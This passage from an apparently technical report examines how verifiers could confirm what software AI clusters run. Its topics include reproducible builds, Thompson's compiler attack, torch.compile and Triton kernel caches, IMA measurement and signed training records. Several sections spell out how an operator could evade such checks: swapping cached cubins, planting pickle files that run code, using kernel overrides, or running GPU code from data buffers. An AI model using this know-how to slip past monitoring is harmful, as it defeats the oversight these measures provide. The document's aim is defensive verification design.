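Of the differing pairs he inspected, 43% contained different system logs and 37% contained different caches or small databases. The Dockerfile's author could delete these leftovers. His test was also lenient, since he ran both builds on one platform with no long delay between them.

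Docker builds become harder to reproduce as time passes. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 72% still worked, and no image had its original hash. Of the 1,096 images whose installed packages they could compare, 70 had exactly the same package versions as the original. Following the usual advice on writing Dockerfiles helped only slightly.

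Software that was once reproducible can stop being so. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had earlier confirmed as reproducible. According to the July summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A rebuild may no longer be possible if a dispute arises two years later, so an agreement should have it done when the operator declares the software, and the parties should keep copies of every input.

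### Finding the right source

Finding the exact version of the source is often the first obstacle to a rebuild. Macaron failed on 3,343 releases in Dietrich and White's study, and in 42% of those cases it couldn't identify where the source was. Projects usually mark a release in their source history with a tag, but like an image tag, it can move. Li, Jiang and colleagues examined 2,984 Python packages and found that tags appeared to work for 85% of them, according to the July summary. Searching for the source of the rest would have meant checking more than 10.3 million *commits* (saved versions of a project). Matching file contents instead cut this to under 65,000 for the whole set.

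*Build provenance* is a signed record of which source, tools and machine produced a binary. It can shorten the search for the right commit, but the commit it names may not be the one that was built. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library, the signed record named the commit that started the release process, and a later commit changed the version number. Macaron rebuilt from the recorded commit, and the build finished without error but produced version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since corrected this.

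Provenance would be most useful for code that the operator refuses to publish. Arko and Asad's Kettle, which Reproducible Builds covers in its May report, runs a build inside an encrypted virtual machine. Kettle records the source commit, the dependencies, the compiler and the hashes of the output, and the processor signs a report that contains the hash of this record. The code's owner can send the source over an encrypted channel, so the host never sees it. A verifier would get signed evidence that the binary that later appears in a server's log was built from a particular version of the secret source.

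The weak point is the hardware. If the operator hosts the build, it has physical access to the machine whose signature the verifier relies on, but if the verifier hosts it, the operator has to worry that the verifier might extract the source. A machine at a neutral site that both sides observe seems more promising.

### What a verifier can rebuild in the AI stack

If a second build produces an identical container image, this confirms which binaries went into the image, but not which source code they were built from. For example, `pip install torch` copies a finished binary into the image. The source of each such binary has to be checked separately.

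| Part | Source code | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, system libraries, Python interpreter | Public | Rebuild, or use other people's rebuilds |
| PyTorch's code for the processor, and the Triton compiler | Public | Rebuild |
| PyTorch's ready-made GPU kernels | Public, but NVIDIA's closed compiler translates it | Rebuild, trusting the compiler |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's mathematical libraries | Closed | Recognise the file |
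| GPU driver | Public for a version of the Linux kernel module, closed for the main libraries and the GPU's firmware | Rebuild the module, recognise the rest |
| In-house scripts | Held by the operator | Read, if the operator agrees |
| In-house compiled code | Held by the operator | Rebuild, if the operator agrees |

Debian compiles PyTorch from source, but its main collection excludes software that needs closed components. Levsen's rates cover only that collection and some firmware, so they don't show whether two builds of the same PyTorch source for NVIDIA GPUs can be identical. In its compiler manual, NVIDIA describes the compilers and assembler for GPU functions as proprietary, so every rebuild of PyTorch's GPU kernels uses tools that the verifier can't inspect.

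The simplest option would be for the parties to build PyTorch once, in an environment they both control, and require operators to use that build. The parties would then not have to reproduce the published packages. Operators who had modified PyTorch for speed would have to submit their changes.

For the closed libraries, such as cuDNN, the verifier can only check that a file is the one NVIDIA distributes. This protects fairly well against an operator acting alone. The operator can't alter the file without changing its hash, and NVIDIA ships the same file to a very large number of customers, so a version made to help one operator cheat would stand out. The protection is weaker between rival states, because one may suspect that the other has influence over NVIDIA. Reproducible builds can't remove that suspicion without the source code.

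The operator's own code is the smallest part of the stack and the hardest to get. The Python scripts need no build, so the operator only has to show them to a reviewer. Compiled extensions require both the source and a rebuild. For the GPU kernels that torch.compile and Triton generate during the job, it also matters whether the same source gives the same kernel on another machine.

### Thompson's compiler

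Rebuilding moves the verifier's trust from the binary to the compiler, which is also a binary. Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984, how someone could exploit this.

1. He changed the source of a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He therefore added a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
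3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but the installed compiler still put the trick into every new compiler and login program it built. Ordinary rebuilding would not expose it, because everyone who used the same infected compiler would get the same infected binary, and the hashes would match.

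David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called *diverse double-compiling*, which needs a second compiler with a different origin. Say C is the suspect compiler's binary, S its source, and T the second compiler. The checker uses T to compile S, which gives a new compiler, C1. C1's machine code differs from C's because T generates code differently, but C1 should behave as S specifies. The checker then uses C1 to compile S again, which gives C2.

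If C has not been tampered with and was originally built by compiling S with a compiler built from S, C and C1 produce the same output from the same input, so C2 will be identical to C. If C contains Thompson's trick, C2 will lack it and the two files will differ. The attack goes undetected only if T contains a matching trick. T can be slow or produce inefficient code without affecting the result. The compiler must give the same output every time, so the method depends on the fixes for timestamps and paths.

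GCC and Clang, the two main open compilers for C and C++, have separate origins, so checkers can use one to test the other. They can't test NVIDIA's compiler this way because its source code isn't public. Dietrich and White point out a more modest gain for Python packages. If two different packaging tools produce equivalent wheels from the same source, the user no longer has to trust one particular tool.

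For an AI agreement, this attack is probably a minor worry compared with the operator's own code. Thompson's compiler had to recognise the program it would sabotage, and a compiler that disguised training as serving would have to recognise training code that changes every week. An operator also has easier ways to cheat, such as giving an approved interpreter an unmeasured script.

### Somebody has to read the source

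Levsen points out in his slides that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. One of the project's maintainers had hidden it in the release files, partly inside what looked like test data. Anyone who rebuilt xz from those files would have got the same backdoor, bit for bit.

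Reviewers for an AI agreement would check whether a job trains or serves a model, rather than look for a backdoor. PyTorch can do both, so reading its source code would not tell them. They could find out by looking in the operator's scripts and configuration for code that updates a model's weights. Operators will want to keep those files secret, so reviewers might have to read them on the operator's premises and take away only the hashes.

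After the first review, reviewers could read only the changed lines, because the hashes show which files are the same. This would keep the work manageable for a production serving system that changes once a month. It would help less with a research group that edits its training code all day, and reviewers would probably have to read those changes in batches afterwards.

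## GPU kernels compiled while the job runs

torch.compile and Triton generate new GPU kernels on the server after the job starts. Even if reviewers have read `train.py` and the verifier has rebuilt PyTorch from source, the example job will still run programs that none of them has examined.

An agreement could ban this, but the ban would slow AI jobs considerably. The online survey *torch.compile* cites tests by Ansel and colleagues (2024) on more than 180 models and one type of GPU, NVIDIA's A100. On average, torch.compile made training 1.41 times as fast and the use of trained models 2.27 times as fast. At that rate, a 30-day training job would take about 42 days without it. The slowdown may well be smaller for the largest models, whose engineers tend to write the most important GPU kernels by hand. But the example job's hand-written kernel also compiles after launch, so the ban would have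 to cover Triton as well.

### Capturing a function

Say the model contains the function below. Its inputs are *tensors*, which are large arrays of numbers, and `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero.

`def step(x, h): return x + 0.5 * torch.relu(h)`

Without torch.compile, PyTorch runs `step` with three ready-made GPU kernels, one each for `relu`, the multiplication and the addition. Each reads its input from GPU memory and writes its result back. torch.compile can replace them with a single GPU kernel that reads `x` and `h` once and writes only the final result.

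TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that captures Python code, runs first. Python lets an extension intercept a function just before running it, and TorchDynamo uses this to go through the bytecode of `step` one instruction at a time. It adds each tensor operation to a graph without doing the arithmetic. Here the graph has two inputs, three operations and one output. TorchDynamo later replaces the function's bytecode with a version that calls the compiled code. All of this happens in the memory of the Python process, so there is no file to hash.

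The graph is valid only for inputs that resemble those of the first call, so TorchDynamo also creates *guards*, conditions that the process checks before each later call. For `step`, they cover the number type and device of `x` and, unless the engineers have allowed variable sizes, its exact size. If a guard fails, torch.compile captures and compiles the function again and keeps both versions. For example, a dataset of 1,000,003 text sequences gives 125,000 full batches of eight and one batch of three. That last batch fails the size guard, so torch.compile produces a new GPU kernel, perhaps weeks into the job. After eight recompilations of one function, PyTorch prints a warning and eventually goes back to ready-made GPU kernels for it.

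Some Python code causes a *graph break*. For instance, TorchDynamo can't put a `print` statement into the graph, so it compiles the operations before the statement, lets Python run the statement, and then captures the operations after it. No GPU kernel can combine operations from both sides of the break, so adding a `print` for debugging can change the generated GPU kernels without changing the mathematics.

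In a training job, a component called AOTAutograd adds the *backward pass*, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. For `step`, the backward pass multiplies an incoming value by 0.5 wherever `h` was positive and by zero elsewhere. AOTAutograd works out these operations before the function first runs and splits the result into a forward graph and a backward graph. It skips this when the job isn't training, so a serving job should generate no GPU kernels for a backward pass. If the verifier found one on a cluster declared as serving, that would be a strong sign of training, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it, because the operator could train without torch.compile.

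### From the graph to machine code

PyTorch next rewrites the graph using a set of about 250 basic operations, compared with the roughly 2,000 variants available to users. TorchInductor, the code generator, then groups operations that one GPU kernel can perform together and writes Triton source code for each group. For `step`, it writes one Triton function that loads a block of `x` and a block of `h`, applies all three operations and stores the result.

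This source code is ordinary Python text, and it is saved to a file. Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* gives the default directory as one like `/tmp/torchinductor_myusername`. The function that loads the file, in PyTorch's *compile_tasks.py*, opens it, reads the text and passes it to Python's built-in `compile`. The Linux kernel handles this as an ordinary read, as with any Python module.

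The file's name comes from a hash of its contents, but the verifier can't rely on the name. According to the source code of PyTorch 2.6, the job writes the file only if no file with that name exists, and the loading function doesn't check that the contents match the name. If an operator put a different program under the expected name, PyTorch would run it.

From this point on, the generated code and the hand-written GPU kernel take the same route. The operator's engineers mark their function with `@triton.jit`, and Triton compiles it when the job first uses it. A blog post by PyTorch follows a small hand-written example through the compiler. It adds two lists of 98,432 numbers in blocks of 1,024, which makes 97 blocks, the last with only 128 numbers in use. The line `output = x + y` takes these forms:

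| Form | What the addition looks like | File in Triton's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Triton source | `x + y`, written for whole blocks | None, the text is in the script |
| Triton IR | An addition of two blocks of 1,024 numbers | `.ttir` |
| Triton GPU IR | The same, with a plan for dividing each block among the GPU's threads | `.ttgir` |
| LLVM IR, the format of a widely used open-source compiler project | Additions of single numbers | `.llir` |
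| PTX | The instruction `add.f32`, carried out by each thread | `.ptx` |
| cubin | Machine code | `.cubin` |

The last two forms are part of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes PTX as instructions for an abstract GPU. A program called `ptxas` translates PTX into a cubin for one type of real GPU.

The Triton IR in PyTorch's example includes the path `/u/saraks/triton_blog/01-vector-add.py` and a line number to show where each operation came from. Two servers that keep the same script in different directories will therefore produce `.ttir` files with different hashes. Their cubins can differ too, because NVIDIA's PTX compiler has an option to keep line-number information. Ordinary compilers have the same build-path problem, and the simplest fix is for every server to keep the script at the same path.

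A verifier who plans to read the PTX should also expect the pipeline to change, because NVIDIA has released a backend that lets Triton produce a newer format, CUDA Tile IR, instead.

### When the driver is the compiler

NVIDIA's driver has to copy a GPU kernel's machine code to the GPU before the kernel can run. The driver also contains a compiler for PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate code, so a program can give it PTX instead of a cubin, which holds machine code. This means a kernel that arrived in a file may also be compiled while the job runs.

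NVIDIA gives the example of a program file that contains PTX and three cubins, built for GPUs with *compute capability* 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6. Compute capability is a version number for the GPU's instruction set. A cubin runs only on GPUs with the same number before the point and the same or a higher number after it, so the 8.6 cubin runs on an 8.9 GPU but not on an 8.0 one. None of the three runs on a 9.0 GPU, so the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts or first uses the code.

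If the cluster's GPUs are newer than its build of PyTorch, the driver could have to compile some of PyTorch's ready-made GPU kernels while the job runs. IMA's hash of the library would identify the exact PTX, but the machine code would also depend on the driver version. The operator's program never receives the finished cubin. According to NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs*, the driver compiles and loads the code in one step and gives the program no control over how it caches the result.

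The same document describes a way around this using NVIDIA's separate PTX compiler library, which returns the cubin to the program. The program can then save and hash the cubin before loading it. An agreement could require programs to do this, or require PyTorch builds that already contain a cubin for the cluster's GPUs. The second rule is easier to check, because the verifier only has to look inside one library.

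### Which files a measurement records

The CPU needs a small program to start a GPU kernel with the right arguments. Triton writes this *launcher* in C, compiles it into a shared library with the server's C compiler, and imports the library into the Python process. A version of Triton for Ascend chips shows these steps, and a patch by SomeoneSerge (2024) modifies the same compiler command in *_build* in Triton's main version.

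IMA handles the launcher and the GPU kernel differently. The launcher contains CPU instructions, so the process maps it as executable, which triggers IMA's hook. The CPU only passes a cubin's bytes to the driver and never executes them, so the Linux kernel treats a cubin as data, like an image or a training text.

In the table, the broad policy again differs from the narrow one by also measuring every file that a process opens for reading.

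| Stage for `step` | Where it is stored | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured graph and guards | Memory of the Python process | Missed | Missed |
| Saved copy of the compiled graph | PyTorch's cache directory | Missed | Recorded if a later job loads it |
| Generated Triton source | PyTorch's cache directory | Missed | Recorded |
| Triton's intermediate forms and PTX | Triton's cache | Missed | Recorded if a process reads them |
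| cubin | Triton's cache | Missed | Recorded when the job loads it from the file |
| Launcher | Triton's cache | Recorded | Recorded |
| Machine code that the driver compiles from PTX | The driver's own storage | Missed | Not reliably recorded |

With the narrow policy, the log contains the hash of the launcher but not of the code that does the computing. If the allowlist was made from the container image, it won't include the launcher's hash, so Keylime would mark the server as failed. An ignore pattern for the cache directory would prevent that failure, but it would also let any other library in the directory pass. A reference value for each launcher would be safer, but the verifier would need the same C compiler to calculate it. In the Ascend version, the cache key covers the C source and the machine type but not the compiler version, so two servers can have different launchers under the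 same key.

The broad policy also has to cover the file systems that hold the caches. PyTorch's default cache directory is in `/tmp`. Some servers keep `/tmp` in memory as tmpfs, and in a container it is normally part of the writable layer on overlayfs. Measurement policies often exclude both tmpfs and overlayfs. The operator can move the caches to a measured disk by setting the environment variables `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` and `TRITON_CACHE_DIR`.

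### The condition for predicting a GPU kernel

Even a complete log gives the verifier only the hash of a cubin, and nobody can publish a reference value for a GPU kernel that depends on the operator's own model. The verifier has to calculate it. Write

K = C(G, S, E)

where K is the cubin, C is the chain of compilers from the graph to the machine code, G is the graph of operations, S is the shapes and number types of the inputs, and E is the environment. E includes software versions, the type of GPU, compiler settings and the results of any speed trials during compilation.

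The verifier can calculate H(K) on its own machine only if it has C, G, S and E, and if C is *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. If the verifier is missing only S, and the batch could have any of 64 sizes, there are up to 64 candidate hashes for each GPU kernel. If C isn't deterministic, the verifier may calculate a different hash from the operator's even with the right inputs.

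PyTorch caches compiled graphs and must not reuse one after a relevant input has changed, so it hashes those inputs into a *cache key*. The source code that computes this key makes a good checklist for a verifier.

| Symbol | What goes into PyTorch's key | Where a verifier could get it |
|---|---|---|
| C | PyTorch's version and Python source files, Triton's version and core files | The approved builds of PyTorch and Triton |
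| G | The graph, the source of hand-written Triton GPU kernels and of the functions they call, an identifier for each custom change to the graph | The approved scripts |
| S | Size and number type of each input | `run.yaml` and the size of the dataset |
| E | Name of the GPU, CUDA version, compiler settings, settings for numerical precision | The declared hardware, the launch command and the environment variables |

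The key doesn't cover the code of any step that engineers add to rewrite the graph. PyTorch identifies such a step only by a label that its author supplies, so an operator could change the step and keep the label. The verifier would have to read the step's code, which is in the operator's scripts or in a library.

Some of PyTorch's code for the key excludes values that vary between runs for no good reason. It leaves out a number that identifies the graph and the index numbers of hand-written GPU kernels, which depend on the order in which the job encountered them. A verifier who compared raw graphs from two runs would see the same differences.

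To compute the key, PyTorch hashes the values of constants that are part of the graph, but only the size and type of ordinary inputs, which normally include the model weights. A verifier could therefore run the operator's script for a few steps on the same type of GPU, using random weights and invented data of the right size, and collect the cubins. The verifier would need the code but not the trained model, so the operator could keep the weights secret. The verifier would also have to test unusual sizes, such as the batch of three, which a short run would miss.

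The remaining question is whether compilation is deterministic. The verifier can inspect Triton's source code but not that of `ptxas`, which is closed. It can instead compile the same PTX a few thousand times on several machines and compare the results. This test could show that the output of `ptxas` varies but could not prove that it never will, though a few thousand matching results would probably be enough for most purposes.

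### Speed trials with more than one right answer

Some operations, especially large matrix multiplications, can run as any one of several GPU kernels that do the same mathematics at different speeds. If the user has turned on *autotuning*, PyTorch generates several candidates, times each one on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Engineers can do the same for hand-written GPU kernels with Triton's `@triton.autotune`.

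The times vary slightly between trials because of temperature, other work on the server and chance. If one candidate averages 10.0 microseconds and another 10.1, either may be faster in a given trial. Servers in the same job, and the verifier's own server, can therefore choose different GPU kernels for the same operation. E includes the result of the trial, which the verifier can't reproduce by repeating the trial.

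The verifier can handle this by generating every candidate with the approved compiler and keeping a list of their hashes to accept. If a model has 40 such operations with 12 candidates each, the list has 480 hashes. This works only if the verifier checks each GPU kernel separately, because a single hash over all 40 chosen kernels would have 12^40 acceptable values.

Alternatively, the operator could hand over its timings, which PyTorch saves in a file. The verifier could then work out which candidate was fastest in each trial and expect exactly one hash. An operator could forge the file but would gain little, since false timings only change which of the approved compiler's candidates is chosen. The agreement could also require the operator to switch autotuning off, which would make the verifier's task easiest but reduce speed somewhat.

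### Caches skip the compiler

The condition K = C(G, S, E) describes a newly compiled GPU kernel. If a job finds a suitable cubin on disk, it loads that file instead of compiling, and the file's contents depend on whoever last wrote it.

Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) gives the formula for Triton's cache key, which is the SHA-256 hash of a string made of five parts. Four are hashes, one each for the Triton installation, the GPU kernel's source and input types, the type of GPU, and the compiler options. The fifth is certain environment variables. Together they roughly cover C, G, S and E. The key becomes the name of a directory, by default under `~/.triton/cache/`, which contains the cubin and usually all the intermediate forms.

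Triton calculates the cache key by hashing the inputs before compiling, so the key doesn't depend on the contents of the cubin. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) points out that Triton loads a cached GPU kernel if the key matches, with no further checks. Red Hat thinks it unclear whether an attacker could exploit this outright, but expects at least crashes and corrupted results. An operator who controls the server can easily exploit it by compiling an approved GPU kernel, replacing the `.cubin` file with another that accepts the same arguments, and starting the job. The operator can leave the approved `.ptx` file next to it as a decoy, so a verifier who reads the PTX should also recompile it and compare the result with the cubin.

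Operators can substitute their own kernels without tampering with the cache. Triton's developer setting `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` replaces the compiler's output with files from a directory the user chooses. A verifier would want the launch policy to forbid this override and require `TRITON_ALWAYS_COMPILE`, which makes Triton ignore its cache and recompile.

PyTorch's own cache is more worrying because it can also bring in Python code. PyTorch saves each compiled graph as a pickle, and unpickling a file can call any function the Python process can import. To look for a match, PyTorch unpickles each file in the directory for that key, whatever its name, before checking its guards. An operator could therefore add a file there that runs arbitrary code inside an approved job. PyTorch can also fetch these entries over the network from a shared database, so the code might never be in a file on the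 server, and IMA would have nothing to record even under the broad policy.

According to Ulgen, PyTorch checks that a cached result comes from the same version of PyTorch and Triton and, for NVIDIA GPUs, the same type of GPU. This prevents accidental mismatches, but an operator can easily make a false entry with the right versions. The same is true of Mega-Cache, a PyTorch feature that packs all these caches into one block of data that a job can load on another machine.

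vLLM, a common program for serving language models, has a further cache. vLLM's *torch compile* recommends copying the whole directory to new servers so that they start faster. A cluster declared as serving may therefore run GPU kernels that another machine compiled months ago.

The simplest defence is to start each job with empty caches, but this slows startup. In Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters running on a server with two AMD GPUs started in 112 seconds without a cache and in about 62 seconds with one. The extra 50 seconds would be negligible for a month-long training job, but would matter to an operator that starts new serving containers all day to follow demand.

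### Signed caches

Red Hat addresses this by signing the cached files. Triton lets users replace its CacheManager, the module that looks for cached files. Red Hat wrote a version that searches several caches in order and checks each file's signature before returning the file's location. In a demonstration, Red Hat replaced the contents of a signed cache file with 4,096 random bytes, and the next run stopped with an "Invalid signature" error.

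The GPU kernels can't be signed while Triton compiles them, because Triton writes a list of the files' locations into the cache. Moving the files to the signed cache changes that list, which would invalidate an earlier signature. Red Hat therefore suggests that a company run its program on a small scale, test the resulting GPU kernels, copy them to a separate directory and sign them there. That suits a service that changes once a month, but a research group that edits its model every day would generate new, unsigned GPU kernels at each launch.

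Red Hat's example configuration lets Triton compile a GPU kernel as usual when the signed cache has no entry for it. An operator could therefore avoid the signature check by deleting the entry. A verifier would want this fallback turned off, and would also want evidence of which public key the server used.

A greater limitation for the example job is that PyTorch and vLLM copy Triton's compiled files into their own caches and load them from there on later runs. Red Hat says its check therefore works only once, when Triton first handles the GPU kernel. In PyTorch 2.6, a saved graph can include Triton's files, which PyTorch writes back to disk when it reuses the graph. The signed cache would protect the hand-written GPU kernel if the script launches it through Triton, but not the one for `step` after the first run.

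Even where the check works, it happens before the launcher loads the file, so an operator could replace the file in between unless the directory is read-only.

Model Cache Vault, a second Red Hat tool, packs a whole Triton or vLLM cache into a container image, which the company signs with Cosign. A server checks the signature, downloads the image and unpacks it before the main program starts. Because Model Cache Vault also packs vLLM's cache, the signature covers the GPU kernels that bypass the CacheManager. But once the server unpacks the files, nothing stops them from being changed.

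A verifier could close this gap with dm-verity. The parties would run the approved job once under joint supervision, pack the resulting caches as a read-only disk and put its root hash in the launch policy. The server would then check each block of a cubin as it read it. The parties wouldn't need a deterministic compiler, because they would fix K directly instead of recalculating it. They would still have to handle any GPU kernel that the supervised run hadn't produced, such as the one for the batch of three.

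### Compiling before the job starts

Operators can also compile everything in advance (*ahead-of-time compilation*) and ship the result as part of the program. Apache TVM's *CUBIN Launcher Guide* shows how to do this with Triton. The developer compiles the Triton function to a cubin, then builds a C++ library that contains the cubin and the code that launches it.

This turns a GPU kernel generated at run time into a prebuilt one. When the job loads the library, the process maps it as executable, and IMA hashes the whole file, including the cubin inside it. Even the narrow policy records the library. The verifier needs one reference value for it, which the parties can produce the same way as for any other binary.

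Red Hat prefers caches because they are more flexible. If a cache has no GPU kernel for the server's hardware, the job compiles one and continues, whereas a program compiled in advance would fail. A verifier would prefer the failure because it stops the job from running GPU code that nobody approved.

To compile the kernels before the job runs, the operator must know all the shapes and GPU types. A cluster with GPUs of compute capability 8.0 and 9.0 needs two cubins for every GPU kernel, and each change to the model requires a new library. The library should also contain no PTX, because the driver might compile it on a GPU that the cubins don't fit. These conditions seem acceptable for a serving system with a fixed model. A training job with a settled design could also meet them, but experimental work could not.

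### Hashing when the driver loads the code

Every method so far tracks files, but a file is only one of several ways for code to reach the GPU, and all of them go through the driver. NVIDIA's *Module Management* lists the functions a program calls to load GPU code, including `cuModuleLoad`, which takes a file name, and `cuModuleLoadData`, which takes the code's address in memory. If the driver hashed the code during these calls and extended a TPM register with the result, the log would cover a cubin whether it came from Triton's cache, came from a network database or existed only in memory.

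Logging would add only about five seconds to a job that loads 1,000 GPU kernels, at the 5.4 milliseconds per log entry that Sailer and colleagues measured in 2004.

The hashes would be useful even when the verifier can't predict them, because each one commits the operator to a particular cubin. An agreement could require operators to keep the cubins, the intermediate forms and the autotuning results for a year. The verifier could then pick some hashes at random, ask for the corresponding files and recompile the kernels. If the driver received PTX, the log would contain the hash of the PTX, and the verifier would need the driver's version to reproduce the machine code.

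Anyone could write a small library that sits between the program and NVIDIA's driver library and does the hashing, but a program could avoid it by calling the driver library directly. Hashing inside the driver library would be harder to avoid, but that library is closed, so NVIDIA would have to add it. A determined operator might still bypass the driver library and send commands straight to the driver's module in the Linux kernel. This would take either unusual code, which a reviewer of the scripts should notice, or a compiled library, whose hash IMA would record. Hashing in the GPU's own firmware would be the strongest version, and again only NVIDIA could provide it.

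A log of load calls would have one line for a GPU kernel that the job loaded once, whether the kernel never started or ran ten million times. The verifier would need to trace what the GPU executes to tell these cases apart.

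## The difference between knowing the code and knowing the computation

A full set of file hashes, like a log of GPU code loads, shows little about what a job computed. Even a verifier that has a hash for every program file on the server and has read the source code behind each one may not know whether the server spent the month training a new model, adjusting an old one or answering users' questions.

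### From a hash to a type of work

The argument for this has four premises:

1. The verifier knows the program P exactly, because H(P) matches source code that reviewers have read.
2. What the machine computes depends on P and on x, which stands for everything P reads, including the configuration, the starting weights, the data and the number of steps.
3. With some choices of x, P serves a model. With others it *fine-tunes* a model, meaning that it trains an existing model a little further on new data, or it trains a new model from scratch.
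4. H(P) is the same for every x.

So a verifier who has only H(P) can't tell which of the three happened. Premise 4 is trivial, since x isn't part of P, and hardly anyone would dispute premise 2. Premise 3 is a claim about a particular program, so it can be false.

The same Python interpreter can run a training script, a chat service or a payroll system, so you can learn almost nothing about the type of work from its hash.

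A training framework, such as the open-source tool Axolotl, is a less extreme case. Many teams use one ready-made and specify the details of each training job in a configuration file. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations. If the configuration instead specifies random starting weights and 15 trillion tokens, the job produces a new model and takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, 1.5 million times as many. An agreement that limits training by the amount of computation would treat these jobs very differently, but the framework's hash is the same for both. The hash still narrows down what a job might be, and a verifier who finds a training framework on a serving cluster has good reason to ask why it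 is there.

A compiled program can contain one model's weights, accept a prompt and return text without having any code for calculating how the weights should change or for saving new weights. No prompt can make such a program train a model, so premise 3 is false.

### When a narrow program is enough

For a fixed serving system, the argument probably does prove too little, because the operator of the serving cluster could simply run a program like the last one. But several conditions have to hold for this to work.

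The program must have no way to take in new code, which rules out a Python interpreter, pickle files and a shell. An ordinary vLLM container fails because it includes Python and PyTorch, and PyTorch contains everything needed for training. Removing the training code from the GPU libraries wouldn't be enough, because the backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, which serving also needs. The CPU program that controls what the GPU multiplies must be limited to serving as well.

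The weights must be fixed too. If the program loads whatever weights file it finds, the operator can serve an undeclared model. The operator could also use the program for training, by making small random changes to the weights, scoring each version on test questions and keeping the best. This is extremely inefficient for a large model, so I would worry more about the undeclared model.

The verifier also needs evidence that nothing else ran on the server, since a narrow program in one container doesn't restrict what other containers run.

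Even with all of this in place, the verifier knows only that the cluster did inference, which can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, another program scores them, and a training job uses the scores to update the weights. The machines that write the answers may do much of the computation, and their software can look just like a serving program. To rule out training, the verifier would have to examine network traffic, rather than code, to see where the answers go.

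Narrow programs also reduce the operator's flexibility, because every new model needs a new build and a new approval. Like signed caches, they suit a stable service much better than a research cluster, and most training happens on research clusters.

### Memory changes after measurement

A narrow program stays narrow only while its memory contains what the server loaded. A hash identifies the code as it was when loaded, but bugs or deliberate changes can alter that code afterwards.

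One answer is to measure again later. Pendergrass and McGill (2013), in *LKIM*, describe a tool that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed with the US National Security Agency to check a running Linux kernel. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the Linux kernel's file on disk and simulates how the server loads that file, which gives the expected contents of memory.
2. From a separate virtual machine, it reads the memory of the running kernel.
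3. It compares the two. They should agree on the code and on important tables, such as those listing which function reads a file.

Each check still covers only one moment. Pendergrass and McGill warn that an attacker could break in between two checks, finish the job and restore the original state, and that stealing a cryptographic key may take only microseconds. The problem is easier for an AI agreement, because training a large model takes days or weeks. If the checks came at random times, a few an hour, an operator running unapproved code would have to put the approved code back before every check. But the tool relies on the software that runs the virtual machines for a true view of memory, and the operator controls that software.

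Repeated measurement also needs an expected value to compare with. The Linux kernel rewrites some of its own instructions as it starts, for example to suit the processor, so the tool has to simulate each change to compute that value. A Python process changes far more, because scripts often replace library functions with their own versions and torch.compile replaces bytecode while the job runs. Repeated checks therefore suit the Linux kernel and compiled libraries much better than the Python part of a job.

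On a CPU, the operating system can prevent memory from being both writable and executable. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that NVIDIA GPUs have no such protection, so a GPU can execute code that a program has written into an ordinary data buffer. An operator could use this to run code that a driver hashing each GPU kernel at load time would miss, because the code would never pass through a load call. The GPU's own attestation doesn't help, because it reports the GPU's firmware and mode, not the GPU kernels it runs.

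### Binding inputs and outputs to the code

If the missing information is x, the server can measure x as well. The signed report then covers more than the program:

report = signature over (H(P), nonce, H(inputs), H(outputs))

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this for fine-tuning. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, explain that a TPM first records the firmware, bootloader and important system files in the usual way. It then links the training procedure (which can be an Axolotl configuration file), the training data and the finished weights. They did this because nobody can check a model's origin by repeating its training, as the same code and data can give different weights each time.

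For the two Axolotl jobs, this kind of record is enough to answer the question. The configuration is a short text, and the operator could show it to the verifier while keeping the data secret. The verifier would hash the text, check that the hash matches the one in the signed record, and read the starting weights and the number of steps from the text.

The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and needed public data, and nobody had audited it or tested how well it resists attack. It also used a virtual TPM, so a verifier would have to trust the cloud provider. Aguirre and Millet write that such records could show that a model's training introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data as future work. I think the second statement is right, because a hash can show which dataset a job used, but somebody still has to examine the dataset.

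*PAL*M* extends the idea to most stages of a language model's life. Its software runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Each report names the operation and includes hashes that depend on what the operation was:

| Operation | Inputs in the report | Output in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Model architecture, configuration, tokenizer, dataset | Trained model |
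| Fine-tuning or compressing a model | Existing model, configuration, tokenizer, type of change, and the dataset if there is one | Changed model |
| Testing a model | Model, tokenizer, test data | Score |
| Answering one prompt | Model, tokenizer, prompt | Answer |

The tokenizer splits text into tokens. Serving and training leave different evidence in this scheme, even though the same virtual machine can do both.

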